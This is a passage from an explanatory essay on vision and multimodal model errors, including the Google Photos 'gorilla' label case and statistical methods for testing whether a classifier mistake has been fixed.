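| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised it, but needed the name to answer correctly | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
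| Recognised it and was wrong even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

The best model answered 20.8% of the original questions correctly in the first group and 34.9% in the second. These scores are low partly because the researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer when given a blank picture.

Most of these errors are gaps in knowledge, and a better image encoder would not fix them. The case in the middle row is closer to that of the five-legged dog, since the model recognises the subject and encodes the fact but doesn't connect them. According to earlier work cited by Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, this happens because the language model identifies the subject so late in its layers that too few remain to look up the fact.

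The recognition test is easy, though, and may understate how often the models fail to recognize the subject of an image. A model could rule out three randomly chosen insects without identifying the species of moth in the image. Random wrong options also made ImageNet easy for GPT-4o. The researchers acknowledge that a model may pass the test without identifying the subject precisely enough to answer the question.

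### A decade of image descriptions

Multimodal models no longer make most of the mistakes that earlier models made on ordinary scenes. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) compared four older captioning models and five multimodal language models released between 2017 and 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Each model wrote one sentence for each of 100 everyday photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. For a still of a nurse giving an injection to a yelping boy, the 2017 model wrote "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man."

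They sorted the errors into five types:

- Detection: the system misses a relevant object, such as a flashlight.
- Recognition: it notices an object but misidentifies it, as when the 2017 model took a doorway for a mirror.
- Hallucination: it mentions something that isn't there, such as a frisbee.
- Scene understanding: it recognises a relevant object but leaves it out of the description.
- Spatial dependence: its description depends on different parts of the picture from a person's.

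The older systems made many more errors of the first four types on the film stills than on the photographs. The multimodal models made almost none of these errors on either set. Their descriptions of the stills were nearly as good as the best human ones, while the older systems' were worse than the lowest-ranked human ones. The multimodal models did about as well on another 100 pictures that had never been online, so they hadn't just memorised the films.

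Spatial dependence errors became less common on the film stills but hardly changed in frequency on the photographs. To measure them, Murlidaran and Eckstein covered a third of the picture at a time and compared how much this changed people's descriptions and the model's. This gives only three numbers per picture to correlate, so some of the remaining errors may be noise. Spatial dependence errors also matter least for the resulting description. Descriptions with one had an average similarity of 0.56 to the best human description, compared with 0.38 for those with a hallucination and 0.71 for those with no error.

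The comparison between generations is not quite even, because the researchers identified errors differently in each. For the older systems, they identified detection and recognition errors from the output of a separate object detector inside the model. For the newer ones, they asked follow-up questions, such as what a person was holding, and a leading question may help a model find an object it had missed. This difference affects how they sorted the errors, but it can't explain why the descriptions themselves improved so much.

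These results are compatible with the failures on altered pictures. Film stills nearly always show things in their usual combinations, so a model that relies on expectation will seldom be wrong about them. The picture of a five-legged dog differs from what the model would expect, just as a picture of a cow on a beach shows the animal without its usual grass.

### Encoder, language model and size

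For colours, materials, shapes and small counts, most of the evidence suggests the fault arises after the image encoder. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports a similar result for deliberately corrupted images. The corruption disturbed the encoder's output about equally whether or not the model answered correctly, and the difference between right and wrong answers appeared around layers 15 to 18 of the 28-layer language model. However, this evidence comes from open models, mostly of modest size, because researchers can't probe the inside of GPT-5 or Sonnet 5. The encoder may still cause a good share of errors, up to 39% for Qwen2.5-VL by the limit above.

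When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the models gave the usual number for a parrot just as often. Recognising the parrot in the picture was enough to produce the error, so the language model can be at fault even when the wording of the question isn't the cause.

Whether larger models will stop making this mistake depends on why "four" is the better guess. Suppose one dog in 10,000 in the training pictures has five legs, and a model miscounts four legs as five 1% of the time. When it counts five, the odds are still about 100 to 1 that the dog has four. Answering "four" is therefore reasonable until the model miscounts fewer than about one dog in 10,000. If this explains the mistake, better vision would eventually fix it, but accuracy on ordinary photographs would hardly show whether it had.

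This account can't be complete. A warning that pictures may be altered should change the odds drastically, but when Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models such a warning, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

Evidence on whether larger models make fewer of these errors is mixed. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested models on wrongly coloured objects and found that the share for which the model favoured the colour shown over the usual one rose from 58% in the small version of InternVL2 to 87% in the large one, and from 75% to 96% for Qwen2-VL. It stayed at 91% for LLaVA-1.5. Larger models also did better on altered counts in most of the open families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, but not in Gemma 3. Vo, Dang and colleagues found that the larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL did worse, giving the usual answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller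 ones. A larger language model may be better at using the picture, but it also has firmer knowledge of what is usual, and either effect can be the stronger one.

Training on examples of this mistake helps, mostly with similar examples. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two versions of Qwen2.5-VL initially got none of the altered animals right. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs, they got 22 to 35% right. The gains were smaller and less consistent on altered objects other than animals, so the models had learned to count legs more accurately but not to check other familiar objects for changes.

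## The Google Photos "gorilla" label, and how to show that a mistake has stopped

A repair can cover less than its headline result suggests, as happened with the training on leg counts. The best-known repair of a category error is in Google Photos. In June 2015, soon after Google released the app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photographs of Black people "gorillas". *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (New York Times, 2023) describes them as photographs of Alciné and a friend. *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent* (Alcine, 2025), a newsletter, describes an image of a high-school friend and family members, and says the app categorised the friend as a gorilla.

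No one who knows what a person is would make this mistake, and it repeats a centuries-old racist insult. Google apologised and stopped applying the label. According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, a Google executive also promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

### Searching for gorillas in 2018, 2023 and 2026

WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports a test with 40,000 images, many of them of animals. The New York Times used 44 images five years later. In both tests the app recognised many kinds of animal, but searches for some or all of these apes and monkeys returned nothing:

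| Search term | WIRED, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |

Google confirmed to WIRED that it was blocking the first three words. The block seems to have grown later, since baboons and orangutans had also disappeared by 2023. A spokesman told The New York Times that Google didn't let the app label anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app couldn't find most primates either, although it returned a picture of Gorilla Tape, which has "gorilla" printed on it.

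Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature that uses its Gemini models. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* still calls it experimental. In March, Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reported that Google had announced a simple way to return to the older search. By July, users could switch between the two from the results page, according to Mangalam's *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* (2026).

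Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the gorilla test since Gemini arrived. Shah's *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (2026) mentions users who say that Ask Photos struggles to find a monkey at the zoo, but the cause could be a block or just poor search. Some word blocks still seem to exist. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got no results for "cannabis" or "marijuana" from either kind of search, but found the same pictures by typing "hemp".

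### Three things "fixed" could mean

"Google fixed the mistake" could mean that the app no longer shows the label "gorilla" on photographs of people, that the classifier no longer confuses people with gorillas, or that whatever caused the confusion is gone.

The block stops the word "gorilla" from appearing, whatever the classifier computes. WIRED uploaded more than 10,000 face images in a separate test, but no number of faces could have revealed whether the classifier still confused people with gorillas, because the app never shows the word. The block also keeps users from finding their photographs of real gorillas.

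Google Lens, a tool for searching the web with a photograph, provides some evidence about what the classifier can do. In 2023, it refused to name a gorilla but returned pictures of other gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist, speculated to The New York Times that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people and were avoiding the risk to their reputations. He may be right, but the Lens result doesn't establish it, because a classifier that recognised every gorilla but also labelled one person in 1,000 "gorilla" would return equally good matches for a picture of a gorilla.

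Two former employees told The New York Times that the error happened because Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees to test the app before its release. Google says it has since diversified its image collections. But a former employee said that, years after 2015, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and that the company fixed the error before release. This suggests that Google had not removed the cause everywhere, though it doesn't show that the fault in Photos persisted, because Nest is a separate product.

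Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, found a related mistake in Google Vision, a labelling service for other companies' software. The service labelled cartoon characters with dark skin "Mammal" but not those with lighter skin, and adding a dark overlay to a character's skin changed the label in most cases. Kayser-Bril argues that outsiders can't identify the precise cause without an independent audit.

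An experiment with CLIP shows how a model's output can improve while its encoder stays the same. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) describes a test in which CLIP classified 10,000 photographs of faces. The possible labels were 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels such as "gorilla", and three crime-related labels such as "thief". CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the original CLIP paper, reports the rates by race for the same test, which range from 0.0% for the group with the lowest rate to 14.4% for Black people.

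When the researchers added "child" to the list, CLIP gave far fewer people under 20 a non-human or crime-related name. CLIP's weights had not changed, so it still represented every face the same way. The new name was a better match for those faces, and removing it would bring the old mistakes back.

### What a test without errors can show

Suppose someone with access to the system behind the app removes the block in a private copy, runs it on photographs of people, and sees no mistakes. If the true error rate is p and the n photographs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

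p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A classifier with an error rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

| Photographs, all classified correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 68 | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

The first row uses the size of ImageNet-M, so a classifier could score perfectly on that set and still make the mistake fairly often. A single error in 300,000 photographs raises the bound to about 1.6 in 100,000.

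Google Photos has over 1.5 billion monthly users, according to Shah. If each of them added one photograph of a person a month, the app would process 50 million a day. An error rate of one in 100,000 would then mean 500 people labelled "gorilla" every day. To lower the bound to one a day, Google would need to test 150 million photographs without a mistake.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after 2015, supported removing the label "at least for a while" because people rarely need to label a gorilla. A rough calculation supports this view. Suppose the app receives one photograph of a gorilla for every 10,000 of people, and one offensive label does as much harm as 1,000 correct gorilla labels do good. The label then does more good than harm only if the app applies it to fewer than one in 10 million photographs of people, and showing that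 the error rate is that low would take about 30 million such photographs without an error. The two ratios are invented, but if the real ones are similar, removing the label is sensible even if the classifier is very good.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and that the test photographs resemble the ones that matter. A real test can easily break both assumptions. If a classifier tends to get a particular person wrong in every picture, 300,000 photographs of 3,000 people count for little more than 3,000 tests, and the bound is about one person in 1,000. If a tenth of the 300,000 photographs show Black people, the bound for them is one in 10,000, ten times the overall figure. CLIP's average of 4.9% likewise included a rate of 14.4% for one group.

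Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. A classifier whose error rate is exactly at the bound passes one test in 20. If a team tries ten such versions, each on new photographs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The team therefore has to report the failed attempts along with the one that passed.

### Why old failures look easier to a new model

Almost any new system looks better when people test it on the old system's failures, as they naturally do to find out whether a mistake has stopped.

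Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 test images, purely at random. It gets about 100 wrong. A second model with the same failure rate also gets about 100 wrong, but only about 10 of those are images the first model failed on. If the second model were tested only on the first model's mistakes, it would seem to have removed 90% of them, even though it is no better overall.

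Real mistakes are less random than this, because models trained in similar ways share many of them. Suppose both models always misclassify 50 of the images, and each fails at random on about 5% of the other 950. Each model again makes about 100 mistakes. The second model misclassifies about 53 of the 100 images that the first got wrong, so 47 of the old mistakes seem to have been fixed, although the second model is no better than the first.

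A simple remedy is to run both models on all 1,000 images, or to collect new images of the same kind as the failures and test both models on those. Retraining the old model from a different random starting point is also a useful control. If the retrained copy correctly labels 40 of the 100 images the old model got wrong, a new model that correctly labels 45 shows little improvement.

### Repairs that add new mistakes

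Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images. If a repaired version corrects 35 of those mistakes but misclassifies 5 images that the old model got right, it makes 70 mistakes in total.

Whether that could be luck depends only on the 40 images where exactly one of the two models is right. If the repair had made no difference, each of the 40 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 5 is about 1.4 in a million. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired comparisons. A quicker version divides the squared difference by the total:

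(35 − 5)² / (35 + 5) = 22.5

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the repair had instead fixed 95 images and broken 65, the number of errors would also fall by 30, but the result would be 30²/160, or 5.6, which is much weaker evidence. The accuracy scores are 90% and 93% in both cases, so a tester needs each model's answer to each image to tell them apart.

The test gives every mistake the same weight, so someone also has to look at the five new ones. If the 35 corrected mistakes were confusions between breeds of terrier and one of the five new ones is a person labelled "gorilla", the repair has made the app worse.

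New mistakes can also fall outside the test. For example, networks trained to ignore the scene in UrbanCars relied more on the second object. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared image-text models trained on 400 million and on 2.32 billion captioned images. The larger collection raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.5%. But when the models had to classify portraits using eight labels, "human being" and seven offensive ones, the average score for "criminal" on Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

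Those scores probably exaggerate what the models would do in practice. Softmax divides 100% among the eight names, and the only harmless one was "human being", which few people would use to caption a portrait. Both models had the same list, though, so the list alone can't explain why the model trained on more data did worse.

*DataComp* (2023), which tested ways of selecting training data, gives a similar example. Its best models gave a non-human label to at most 0.1% of faces in any group, far below CLIP's 14.4%. But one of them gave a crime-related label to a significant share of people, and another was often worse. *DataComp* tested the two sets of labels separately, so the models can't have avoided non-human labels by choosing crime-related ones instead. A test for only "gorilla" and "animal" would have missed the crime-related mistakes.

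### When the test is in the training data

A model may also pass because its training data included the test images and their labels. Many current models learn from images collected across the web, where researchers usually publish their test sets.

A model that fails on 10% of new images would get all 68 images in a small test right only about once in 1,300 attempts (0.9⁶⁸). If it had memorised 60 of them with their labels, it would get the other eight right 43% of the time, so a perfect score would be very weak evidence that it classifies new images correctly.

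Alciné's screenshot is a bad test image for a related reason. News sites have printed it for years next to the word "gorilla", so a model trained on web images and captions may have learned to connect the two. Such a model might label the picture "gorilla" because it memorized an article, or label it correctly because its training data included a corrected copy.

Removing exact copies from the training data helps, but it misses crops, screenshots and photographs taken a second later. A safer test uses new photographs that were taken after the developer collected the training data and have never been posted online. The tester can also compare the model's scores on the old images and on new ones of the same kind. If it scores much higher on the old images, then probably either the model has memorised some of the answers or the developer has adjusted it to suit that test.

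### Searching for the mistakes that remain

Testing random photographs is an inefficient way to find a mistake that happens only in unusual conditions. Suppose a classifier fails on 30% of photographs of people in dim light among trees, and these make up one in 10,000 of all photographs. A tester would need about 33,000 random photographs to expect one failure. With ten photographs of the right kind, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 97%, but it is difficult to know which kind to try.

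Slice discovery looks for such groups automatically. A slice is a set of images with something in common, such as dim light, on which a classifier does unusually badly. In *Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues used an image-text model to turn each test image into a representation. A program then grouped images that had similar representations and on which the classifier made similar mistakes. To describe what the images in a group shared, it looked for a phrase whose representation was close to what set the group apart.

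They tested Domino on 1,235 slices that they already knew about. It found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of cases. Domino is therefore useful for finding faults, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that none remain. If there is a 50% chance that a fault is present, and a method that finds 36% of faults finds nothing, the chance falls only to 39%. Slice discovery also can't find a group that is missing from the test images, and it may overlook differences that the image-text model doesn't represent.

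Adaptive testing gets around the shortage of images by fetching new ones during the search. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool for this called AdaVision. The user describes a kind of image in words, and the tool retrieves matching pictures from a web collection of about five billion. For a few of these, the user marks whether the classifier was right, and the next round retrieves pictures closer to the failures. When a topic is exhausted, a language model suggests new topics.

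In user studies, people found serious faults this way in leading systems for classification, object detection and captioning. The groups they found had failure rates two to three times as high as those found by automatic clustering. Because the tool steers towards failures, the images it retrieves will usually have a higher failure rate than the group as a whole. An unbiased estimate of the group's rate needs new images that match the final description. Gao and colleagues did check their repairs on unseen images. Further training on the failures fixed the faults in those images too, without lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

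An adaptive search shows that a fault exists and roughly where, but its results can't be used to calculate the 3/n bound, which assumes that nobody chose the images for their difficulty. A tester needs the search to find weak groups, and needs random samples to measure how common the mistakes are.

### Evidence that would settle the Google Photos case

For Google Photos, the test would have to run on a copy of the system with the block removed. It would need new photographs of people who had agreed to take part, including enough Black people to give a useful bound on the error rate for that group alone. It would also need photographs of gorillas, because a classifier can avoid mislabeling people as gorillas by never using the label, as the app has done since 2015.

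The testers should vary the surface cues that might push a photograph of a person towards "gorilla". WIRED found that searching the app for "forest", "jungle" and "zoo" returned some of its ape photographs, so background is an obvious cue to vary. The same person could appear in a forest and in a kitchen, in bright and dim light, and in sharp and blurred pictures. Kayser-Bril's overlay is a simple version of this test, because it changes only the skin tone in the drawing. A randomized smoothing certificate could not replace these tests, because it covers only far smaller changes.

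Next, people who know which labels would be insulting, and to whom, should conduct an adaptive search. They should read every label the system gives to people and compare them across groups, since "gorilla" could have been replaced by "animal" or "thief". Kayser-Bril reports that after Google Vision labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", Google began showing that label only when the software was highly certain. Raising the threshold may well stop most such mistakes from appearing, but it doesn't change the underlying scores.

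The former employees' explanation of the cause is plausible, and Google could test it by training three copies of the 2015 classifier: one on the original collection, one with photographs of Black people added, and one with the same number of photographs of other people added. If the explanation is right, the second copy should make the mistake much less often than either of the others.

Outsiders can do part of this work for models trained on public data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a collection of 400 million captioned images. They could predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion from how often men and women each appeared with particular concepts in the data. This is a correlation, and confirming that the data caused the bias would require changing the data and retraining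 the models.

The researchers would then look inside the original copy for whatever raises the "gorilla" score on photographs of people. Switching it off should remove most of the mistakes, and putting it into the repaired copy should bring them back. If both happen, Google would know more than it could learn by counting errors. It could work out which other photographs are likely to trigger the same confusion, including kinds nobody had thought to test.
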